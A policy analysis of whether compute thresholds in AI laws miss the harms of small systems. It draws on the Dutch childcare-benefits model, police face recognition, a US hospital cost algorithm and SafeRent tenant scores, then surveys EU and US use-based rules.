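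Civil-rights advocates had raised similar points when Biden issued his order in October 2023, usually without mentioning compute. In CNBC's *Biden's AI order didn't go far enough to address fairness* (2023), Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said that officials should first ask whether to use an algorithm for a government service at all. If they did, he wanted "robust audits for discrimination" beforehand. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted more attention to how developers train models. Measuring a model's training compute or testing its capabilities would not settle Venzke's question, because even a very weak system can be the wrong way to decide who gets help.

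In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal write that compute thresholds "falsely correlate compute quantities to the capabilities of AI models". They also object to the focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons when armies already use AI for surveillance and to choose targets. They cite Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel has used in Gaza, which are not foundation models. They argue that the executive order's reporting threshold effectively exempted the military's existing use of foundation models, because almost no model reached it.

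A lower threshold would not have closed every such gap. In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice noted that the order separately exempted AI in national-security systems from its rules on government use. That exemption applied to models of any size.

Governor Newsom made several of these arguments when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

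These objections call for different changes. The bill covered too few models if small ones may be just as dangerous, and too many if large ones often do harmless work. A rule based on use could answer both objections, but only for harms that a regulator can control by supervising the user. In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that restrictions on use are unenforceable once a dangerous system exists, so the state has to regulate its development. His reply is convincing for a model that anyone can download and use to plan an attack, but much less so for asylum screening, where the user is a government office that a court can order to stop.

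A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no test based on how people use the model. He had presented the threshold as a fundamental flaw in his veto message, but he accepted it once the duties were lighter.

### The same argument for lighter rules

Companies and their trade groups have also objected to regulation aimed at large models, and they usually want less of it. SB 1047 met strong opposition from the technology industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, called Biden's order an "AI red tape wish list" in Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023). Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that the order would lead the government to regulate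 private individuals' computing, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2023). These objections are about cost and state power and don't depend on any view about discrimination.

Cohere is harder to classify because its policy paper makes much the same case as van der Geest about data and context, but a compute threshold could apply to its own models. Cohere also made Command R and Aya 23, two of the small models that beat larger ones in Hooker's essay. Hooker has since left Cohere to co-found Adaption Labs, a startup that is betting against further scaling, according to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*. These interests are relevant, but outsiders can check the leaderboard scores. Hooker's recommendations would not obviously help Cohere either, since she wants regulators to examine the riskiest few per cent of models every year, including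 those already in use.

Independent academics were sceptical too. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford favour keeping AI models openly available. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, they thought it unlikely that compute "or any other predetermined criterion" could anticipate how risky an individual model would be. They still expected that reports from many developers could help the government understand the overall risks. They also predicted that some developers would stay just below the threshold if reporting became a burden.

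If compute is a poor guide to risk, a legislature could respond by repealing the duties or by extending oversight to systems it had ignored. The argument about compute is consistent with either response, so to justify the second, civil-rights critics must also argue that systems below the threshold do serious harm that the law ought to prevent.

### Three charges in one objection

Critics object that threshold laws state a false theory of harm, leave small systems unregulated, and draw attention and money away from present harms. They often raise all three objections in the same paragraph, and Van der Geest makes all of them. But the objections are independent. A government could understand AI harm well and still spend its whole budget on frontier models, or it could misunderstand AI harm and already have good anti-discrimination laws.

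Discrimination, privacy and consumer laws mostly determine whether small systems are unregulated, so the wording of the thresholds can't answer that question. The wording does show what legislators intended when they chose compute.

### What the laws assume about harm

The preamble to the EU's AI Act comes closest to stating the theory that critics attribute to the Act. Recital 111 states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". It describes compute more cautiously, as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

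The link between capability and risk sounds absolute here because it is part of a definition. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes systemic risks as specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. A benefits formula that harms a million people, however seriously, does not pose a systemic risk in this sense. The Act covers such systems in its separate rules on high-risk uses, and Cohere acknowledges that these rules apply regardless of training compute. Van der Geest's article describes the 10^25 threshold without mentioning those high-risk rules, which makes the Act seem to rely on scale more than it does.

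Even within the systemic-risk rules, compute alone does not decide how a model is classified, since a developer can contest the presumption under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*. The Commission can also add smaller models. *Article 51* requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent", so a model can qualify because many people use it.

By its supporters' own account, compute falls short of the standard the EU set for thresholds. A later passage of Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has put online, says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and of the systemic risk that comes with them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) praises the way the Act uses compute, but calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

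California's SB 53 gives compute a firmer role, because a foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model, one trained with 9 × 10^25 is not, and neither the developer nor the state can argue otherwise. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk from a frontier model, so if the smaller model could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger would not meet the definition.

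The legislators' finding that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risk makes no sense under that definition. They evidently knew that the danger might not stay above 10^26. Another finding gives a practical reason for the line, which is to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The statute encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report safety incidents that involve their smaller foundation models. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. It must also look at recent evidence, but the stated aim is to keep the definitions at the frontier of AI development, and the statute doesn't require it to look for smaller models that have become dangerous.

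So the charge that these laws state a false theory of harm is mostly wrong. The EU treats compute as evidence that a developer can contest, and California's legislators expressly acknowledged that models below their threshold could be dangerous. Van der Geest also writes that Biden's order defined "high-risk models" by compute, but the order did not use that term and was no longer in force when her article appeared.

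A weaker form of the objection is fair, especially in the United States. Legislators there wrote rules that work as if models trained with less than 10^26 operations posed no catastrophic risk, although they had said in the legislative findings that such models might. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls the wider outlook "Big Compute", a set of scientific hypotheses that also favours a few companies and a convenient way of governing them. Officials who spend years examining a few large developers may come to look for danger only there, despite those findings.

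### Whether thresholds distract from present harms

The journal *Nature* made the distraction argument bluntly in a 2023 editorial: "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. The same year, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern School of Business made the point more carefully in Just Security. He liked much of Biden's order, but feared that by addressing almost every imaginable risk it would fail to prioritize present dangers such as deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud.

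This could happen in at least two ways. Talk of catastrophe could make the public less worried about everyday harms, or it could draw away money and staff that institutions would otherwise devote to them. Researchers have tested the first possibility directly.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group saw five headlines about existential threats from AI, other groups saw five about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

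The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, participants who saw these headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and in which every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

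This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments. The participants read five short items in one survey, while legislators have budgets to divide and may hear from lobbyists and experts for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the result as evidence about individuals that does not settle questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

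Critics mostly describe how thresholds could divert money and staff from other harms. Hooker says governments are severely short of technical staff, so time spent on one kind of risk is hard to replace. Cohere adds that compliance could occupy companies' safety teams, who would otherwise work on bias and misinformation. Both arguments are plausible, but neither Hooker nor Cohere counts the people or hours involved.

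*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in the related argument that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did increase investment, present harms would not necessarily get less attention.

The legislative record gives the charge little support. Biden put civil-rights measures and the compute threshold in the same executive order. In AI Now Institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, Myers West, who later criticised compute thresholds, welcomed the order's attention to labour, privacy and civil rights, and said that nobody can deal with future risks "without adequately dealing with the present". In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen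 bills on specific, known AI risks. Politicians can evidently pass both kinds of law at once, although these examples can't show what they would have done without worries about catastrophe.

Competition for staff would be more likely to show up in enforcement. The two California agencies that receive incident reports under SB 53 and review its definitions are not civil-rights agencies. But the state's Attorney General brings civil-rights cases and must also publish a yearly report on whistleblowers under SB 53. The number of lawyers that office assigns to each could help show whether frontier AI is taking staff away from discrimination work in California.

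## Discrimination and surveillance by systems that needed little compute

The civil-rights case against compute thresholds depends on evidence that systems far below them do serious harm. Four well-documented examples are a Dutch model that ranked benefit claims, the face-recognition software that American police use, a program that picked patients for extra health care, and a score that landlords use to screen tenants. These examples confirm the critics' main point, but critics sometimes blame the algorithm for more of the damage than it caused, especially in the Dutch case.

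### The Dutch benefits model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office ran a "risk classification model" every month before it paid childcare and rent benefits. The developers built the model by comparing correct and incorrect past applications. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. One factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who weren't citizens got higher scores, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

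Low-scoring applications went through automatically. Staff checked the highest-scoring ones by hand and decided each one, but the software did not show them why an application had scored high. The model selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. These figures come from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office that the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer) put online.

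The penalties caused much of the harm. The tax authority could reclaim everything a family had received if one signature was missing from a childcare contract. If a parent labelled a fraudster by staff owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. Amnesty International describes parents who asked what they had done wrong and got no answer, and families who lost homes, jobs and marriages. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

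The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a study by the country's human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, then examined the records of everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018. The table shows how many times more often each measure affected people of foreign origin than people of Dutch origin.

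| Measure | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection by a rule that flagged large benefit payments | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Fraud investigations centred on childcare providers | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

The rule about large payments hardly counts as AI, yet its effect was almost as unequal as the model's, and that of the fraud investigations was far more unequal than either. The ratios don't show what caused the differences. Poorer families receive larger benefits, for instance, so a rule about large payments will affect any group with lower incomes more often. The institute still considered the ratios strong enough for a legal presumption of discrimination. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) explains that the tax authority must now show in each complaint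 that it did not discriminate.

Van der Geest puts too much of the blame on this lightweight system in writing that it led to unjust debts, family separations and even suicides. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the government has recognised only about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal, a small minority of all recognised victims. The Eerste Kamer study also compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. Staff were strict with both groups, and the study found no sign that they treated the first more harshly. In the childcare sample, 221 of the applicants selected by the model did not fully answer a request for information, and staff sent reminders to only 71 of them. In the comparison group, they reminded 14 of the 197 applicants who did not fully answer.

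The benefits office was investigating itself, although two outside professors validated the method. The study's comparison group for rent benefits also proved unsuitable. Amnesty writes that selection immediately suspended a family's payments, whereas the office says that it delayed new benefits but that existing ones continued until staff had finished the check. In any case, the study can't clear the model of discrimination, because it examined how staff treated people after selection, not whom the model selected.

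Of the 69,577 parents who applied, the government had recognised 43,753 as victims by the end of 2025 and awarded them about €40,400 each on average, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). A document from the Eerste Kamer (2026) puts the total at more than €1.7 billion. But in June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of these parents had not been victims and that senior officials had ignored warnings about it, according to an English summary in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). State secretary Sandra Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the underlying records show only that the office sent standard letters, not how parents responded.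 She also refused to reassess the cases, so the number of victims may never be settled.

The harm hasn't ended. More than 20,000 parents have claimed compensation for further losses, and the government hopes to settle these claims by the end of 2027. It also plans to apologise in January to children whom the authorities took from affected families, according to Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026). NL Times reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination.

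### Police face recognition

American police use face recognition to identify unknown suspects in photographs, often stills from security cameras. A neural network turns the suspect's face into a list of several hundred numbers, and is trained so that photographs of the same person get similar lists. The software compares this list with those for a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos and returns the closest faces, with a similarity score for each. Police departments commonly have a policy that a match isn't enough for an arrest.

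Police have often made arrests with little evidence beyond a face recognition match. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the thief's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the photographs by eye and thought the two women looked alike, but didn't check whether Williams could have been in Maryland.

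Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams, list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. In at least seven of the cases, police put a photograph of the person the software suggested into a line-up with photographs of people who looked less like the suspect. The software had picked that person out of a whole database for looking like the suspect, so a witness who then chose the same person added very little independent evidence.

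One of the 14, Robert Dillon, sued two Florida police departments in 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software had given his photograph a similarity score of 93%, although he lived more than 300 miles from the scene. The score measures how closely two faces resemble each other by the network's criteria, not the chance that Dillon was the suspect, and a stranger can closely resemble a grainy picture.

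Other counts differ from the ACLU's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the documented total at nine or more in March 2026. The AI Incident Database includes a Nebraska man, arrested on the word of a Kentucky detective, who isn't on the ACLU's list. All of these counts are minimums, since a defendant may never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. According to Biometric Update, nine of the ten cases public by August 2025 involved Black people. More recent additions, including Williams and Dillon, are white.

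Detroit police made three of the wrongful arrests. Under a 2024 settlement, they can no longer ask for a warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Face-recognition searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's AI-written summary *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). This kind of software presumably still makes mistakes in Detroit, but officers use it less and need more evidence before they act on a match.

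Accurate matches can also do harm, because people may stay away from a demonstration for fear of being identified. By mid-2022, 263 local police departments were using the Florida system that produced Dillon's match. Biometric Update cites reporting by Wired that police have used the system to try to identify peaceful protesters and that nobody audits it for misuse.

### The health-care algorithm

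Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so the hospitals and insurers use software to choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the scores that one widely used commercial product had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

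The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, using insurance records of age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and past costs. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The researchers found that, at the cut-off score for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The developer had used cost to stand in for need, which built that inequality into the score. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients equally often, the Black share of automatically selected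 patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The study cites an industry estimate that software of this kind scores about 200 million Americans a year, but it doesn't estimate how many patients missed out on help. The developer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84% without a larger model. A 2024 federal rule gave hospitals until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools, but it didn't require them to publish the results, so it is hard to know what they have done since.

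### Tenant screening

SafeRent Solutions sells American landlords a score meant to predict whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied to rent a flat using a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of the rent directly to the landlord. The management company turned her down because of her score. She sent evidence that she had paid her rent on time for years, but the company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

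Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, filed a class action. They argued that the score relied on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. If a voucher covers $1,500 of a $2,000 rent, the landlord depends on the tenant for only $500, so an old credit-card debt is a much weaker predictor of whether the rent will be paid. Black and Hispanic applicants have lower credit scores on average and were more likely to use vouchers, so ignoring vouchers affected them most. The class had more than 400 members, according to press reports.

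In 2023 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, including a fair-housing claim against SafeRent, even though landlords make the final decision. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts have checked that score for fairness. No court decided whether the score discriminated, so this case is weaker evidence of bias than the hospital study, but it is still good evidence of how a company can treat a crude score as final.

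### How little compute these systems need

Nobody has published the training compute of the Dutch model, but a similar one is easy to work out. Suppose a developer fits a scoring formula to 100,000 past applications with 50 features each, and goes through the records 100 times. For each feature of each record, the computer performs about two operations to calculate the score and two more to work out how to adjust the weight:

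4 × 50 × 100,000 × 100 = 2 × 10^9 FLOP

A different fitting method might bring the total closer to 10^10 operations. A laptop that performs 10 billion operations a second would finish the fitting in between a fifth of a second and a second, but would need about 32 million years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Face recognition takes much more compute. Police suppliers generally don't disclose how they train their networks, but *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2019), an influential research paper, gives enough detail for an estimate. Its 100-layer network needs about 2.4 × 10^10 operations to process one face. Training takes roughly three times as many, as it does for a language model, or about 7.3 × 10^10 operations per image. The network trained for 180,000 steps on 512 images each, or about 9.2 × 10^7 images counting repeats.

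(7.3 × 10^10) × (9.2 × 10^7) ≈ 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP

That is close to 10^19 operations, about 1.5 million times below the EU threshold. A commercial supplier may well use more data and a larger network, but even with ten times as many images and ten times as many operations per image, the total would still be about 15,000 times below the threshold.

Both figures are estimates, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the argument. Legislatures could not solve the problem by lowering their compute thresholds. A threshold low enough to include this face-recognition network would also cover many harmless research models, and one low enough to include the scoring formula would cover almost any statistical analysis a student runs on a laptop.

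### Why a small model can do so much harm

A more capable model would not have solved the problem at the hospital. If two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $9,000 next year and the other $7,200 because she finds it harder to see a doctor, a model that predicted costs perfectly would still rank her lower. The developer had chosen the wrong thing to predict, and extra compute would only have made the predictions more precise. SafeRent's critics make a similar complaint about missing information. A larger model can't account for a voucher that isn't in its input data.

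In the Netherlands, a more accurate model might have made things worse. The rules treated small paperwork errors much like fraud, so a model better at finding them would have exposed more families to the same penalties. Allowing caseworkers to excuse trivial mistakes would have prevented most of that harm, whichever model selected the families.

A more accurate face recognition network produces fewer false matches, but their number also depends on the size of the database and on the match threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a face. Suppose police search 8 million licence photos for a man who isn't among them, with a threshold at which the software wrongly matches one stranger in 100,000. The search will return about 80 innocent people. Without retraining the network, the police can raise the threshold so that the software wrongly matches only one in 10 million.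 They can then expect fewer than one false match, although they will also miss more real suspects. Software that always returns the nearest faces, however poor the match, will return someone even when the suspect isn't in the database.

People made the final decision in both the Dutch and the police cases, but their check was weak because they had little independent information. Dutch caseworkers saw a high-risk application with no explanation, and detectives saw a face that the software had picked for its resemblance to the suspect. Human checks also fail with cameras that read licence plates. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian legal group, attributes about a third of the errors in the cases it identified to machines and the rest to people who entered the wrong information or misread the result. In San Diego, officers looking for a red Alfa Romeo arrested all three people in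 a different one that had been five miles from the crime.

A mistake also lasts longer when the person affected can't challenge it. Louis had evidence in her favour, but nobody would consider it. The Dutch model's 93,000 selections led to 3,700 formal objections and only 334 court appeals. Some people may have accepted that their claims were wrong, but others couldn't find out what they had allegedly done wrong.

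These harms grow with the number of people scored. A prejudiced letting agent affects the applicants for a few buildings, while a company that sells one score to landlords across the country can repeat the same omission in every application. An error that affects 1% of people harms two people in an office that scores 200 and 100,000 in a system that scores 10 million, yet the formula needs no more training compute at the larger scale.

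### Whether bias grows with scale

Defenders of thresholds can reply that large models also cause some of these harms, and that employers and public agencies have begun using them in place of simple formulas. If bias grew reliably with scale, a compute threshold would at least pick out the most biased models.

In recent research, the direction of bias depends on the data, the training and the kind of bias, so a model's compute is a poor guide to how fairly it will treat people. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 models that connect images with text, and found that the choice of training data predicted their social bias best, while the model's design had little effect. Models that performed better often had more bias, as did those trained on data filtered to improve performance. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large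 language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five well-known language models scored about 361,000 made-up résumés. They generally scored women higher and Black men lower than white men with similar qualifications, enough to change the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to avoid open prejudice still linked certain names with lower-status jobs. Biometric Update reported in 2026 that some of the best face recognition algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups in US government tests, though most of those tested have shown some bias.

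Defenders of compute thresholds have a better argument about surveillance. A large language model can read a million private messages and summarise what each sender thinks of the government, which a scoring formula can't do, and a more capable model will do it better. The argument doesn't extend to identifying people in a crowd, which a network trained with about 10^19 operations can already do.

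## Which laws cover small systems that fall below the thresholds

A system below a compute threshold is exempt from the duties that come with the threshold, such as publishing a safety framework, but other laws apply regardless of training compute. The Dutch data protection authority fined the Dutch tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 over a small system, and tenants sued SafeRent over another, relying partly on the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

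Thresholds do not exempt small systems from regulation altogether, so critics who claim this are wrong. But the other laws may still be too weak or too late, or leave out the systems that matter.

### Two layers of law

The Center for Data Innovation puts discrimination, surveillance and data misuse in a separate layer of law, where the rules depend on how people use a system, not how they build it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue similarly in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to California's advisers on frontier AI. They write that rules on algorithmic discrimination concern different systems, companies and trade-offs from rules on cyberattacks, so legislators should decide separately which systems each set covers.

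Suppose one employer filters job applications with a scoring formula that took 10^9 operations to fit, and another uses a language model trained with more than 10^26. A use-based rule on hiring protects both employers' applicants equally. The language model's developer also has duties under the frontier laws, because somebody might use the model to plan an attack. The only effect of adding a compute threshold to the hiring rule would be to exempt the first employer.

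This division of work is sensible, but it protects people only where both layers exist. In August 2026, the Center for Data Innovation gave three American examples of the second layer, of which only the Illinois one was fully in force. Colorado's statute and the main duties in California's privacy rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

The table sets out the main use-based rules. None of them has a compute threshold.

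| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | A practice on a short list | Do not sell or use the system | Mostly national authorities | February 2025; two bans from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A listed use, such as hiring, benefits or policing | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027 |
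| EU data protection law | Processing of personal data | Lawful and fair processing; limits on fully automated decisions | Data protection authorities, courts | May 2018 |
| US federal agencies' own AI | A "high-impact" use by a federal agency | Testing, impact assessment, human oversight, appeals | The agencies, under White House policy | April 2026 |
| Colorado SB26-189 | Software that materially influences an important decision | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review | Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
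| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | An employer's use of AI in decisions about staff | No discriminatory effect; notice | State human rights agencies, courts | 1 January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Automated systems in hiring and management | No discrimination; keep records for four years | Civil Rights Department, courts | October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | A business lets software replace human judgement in a significant decision | Notice, access, a right to opt out | Privacy agency, Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
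| US discrimination law | A decision about a job, home or loan | No discrimination, whatever the method | Federal agencies, courts | 1960s and 1970s |

### The European rules

Article 5 of the AI Act, which is online as RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, bans some practices outright. These include using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and "social scoring" that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

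The high-risk list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* is much longer and includes systems that filter job applications, score credit, decide school admissions, assess benefit claims, identify people by their faces or help examine asylum applications. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage their risks, examine the training data for bias and keep technical documentation. Public bodies that use them will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

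A supplier can decide for itself that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as translating an application. This exception is never available for a system that profiles individuals. A supplier that uses it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, kept the registration but removed the summary of the supplier's reasons from the public entry. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected applicants can no longer see the summary.

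Data protection law is older and applies to any organisation that handles personal data, whether or not it uses AI. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. An organisation therefore can't always avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the computer recommends.

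The EU's AI Office will supervise some high-risk systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those inside the largest online platforms, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National authorities will usually supervise systems such as benefits formulas and tenant scores, and several governments have been late in setting up their authorities.

### The American rules

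The civil-rights section of Biden's 2023 executive order mostly told federal agencies to write guidance for others. For example, the housing department published guidance in 2024 on how fair-housing law applies to tenant screening. Another part led to binding rules for the agencies themselves. From December 2024, they had to test any AI that affected people's rights, including for discrimination, and stop using it if they couldn't meet the standard.

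Trump rescinded the whole order in January 2025, and the federal employment agency removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website the same month. The White House replaced the rules for federal agencies in April 2025. The new rules still require testing, impact assessments and an appeals process for high-impact uses, including benefit decisions and face recognition by federal police. They drop the specific instructions on discrimination and let agencies grant themselves waivers. They don't bind state governments, local police or private companies.

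The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation" to produce a score, ranking or recommendation about a person. The law applies only when that output materially influences a decision about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. It covers simple formulas but excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

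Anyone who uses such a system must tell people about it in advance. After a decision that goes against someone, the user has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with the authority to overturn the result, who must look at the underlying evidence and not just default to the system's output. This law directly addresses the problem Mary Louis faced when SafeRent's score led to a refusal she could not appeal. However, it requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a large landlord may still be able to refuse one.

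The law does much less about the hospital algorithm. It exempts hospitals and insurers subject to the federal health-privacy law from most of its requirements, except in decisions about jobs and financial assistance. Otherwise, they only need to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology.

A 2024 amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. Workers can file complaints with the state and later go to court, which makes this one of the stronger laws, but it covers only employment.

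California has two sets of rules. Its civil-rights regulator made clear in October 2025 that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated systems. The privacy regulator's rules cover housing, lending, education and health care as well as work, but they apply only when software replaces human judgement entirely or almost entirely. A company can avoid them by having an employee seriously consider each case before deciding. They also apply only to businesses, so they don't protect people dealing with a benefits office or the police.

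Ordinary discrimination law covers more decisions than any of these AI laws. Under federal employment law, a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if the employer meant no harm, unless the employer can show a business need for it. This rule, called disparate impact, suits cases about algorithms because the claimant doesn't have to prove that a programmer was prejudiced. The Supreme Court has accepted similar claims under fair-housing law.

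Federal enforcement of disparate-impact law has weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, which include most police departments and state benefit agencies. Individuals can still sue over jobs and housing if they discover that an algorithm was involved and can afford the case.

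### The benefits model under European and Colorado law

Suppose a European benefits office began using a copy of the Dutch model in December 2026. The model would probably count as an AI system under the Act, because its developers worked out the weights from past applications. The Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover the other Dutch selection rule, which flagged large payments. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to both.

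A claimant might succeed in arguing that the model is a banned form of social scoring, since it treated people worse because of their citizenship, but relying on the high-risk list would be much safer. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page of draft examples, describes a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a caseworker investigates. It classes the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal, even though a person makes the decision. The Dutch model worked in almost exactly this way. Because it profiled individuals, the office could not use the exception for minor tasks.

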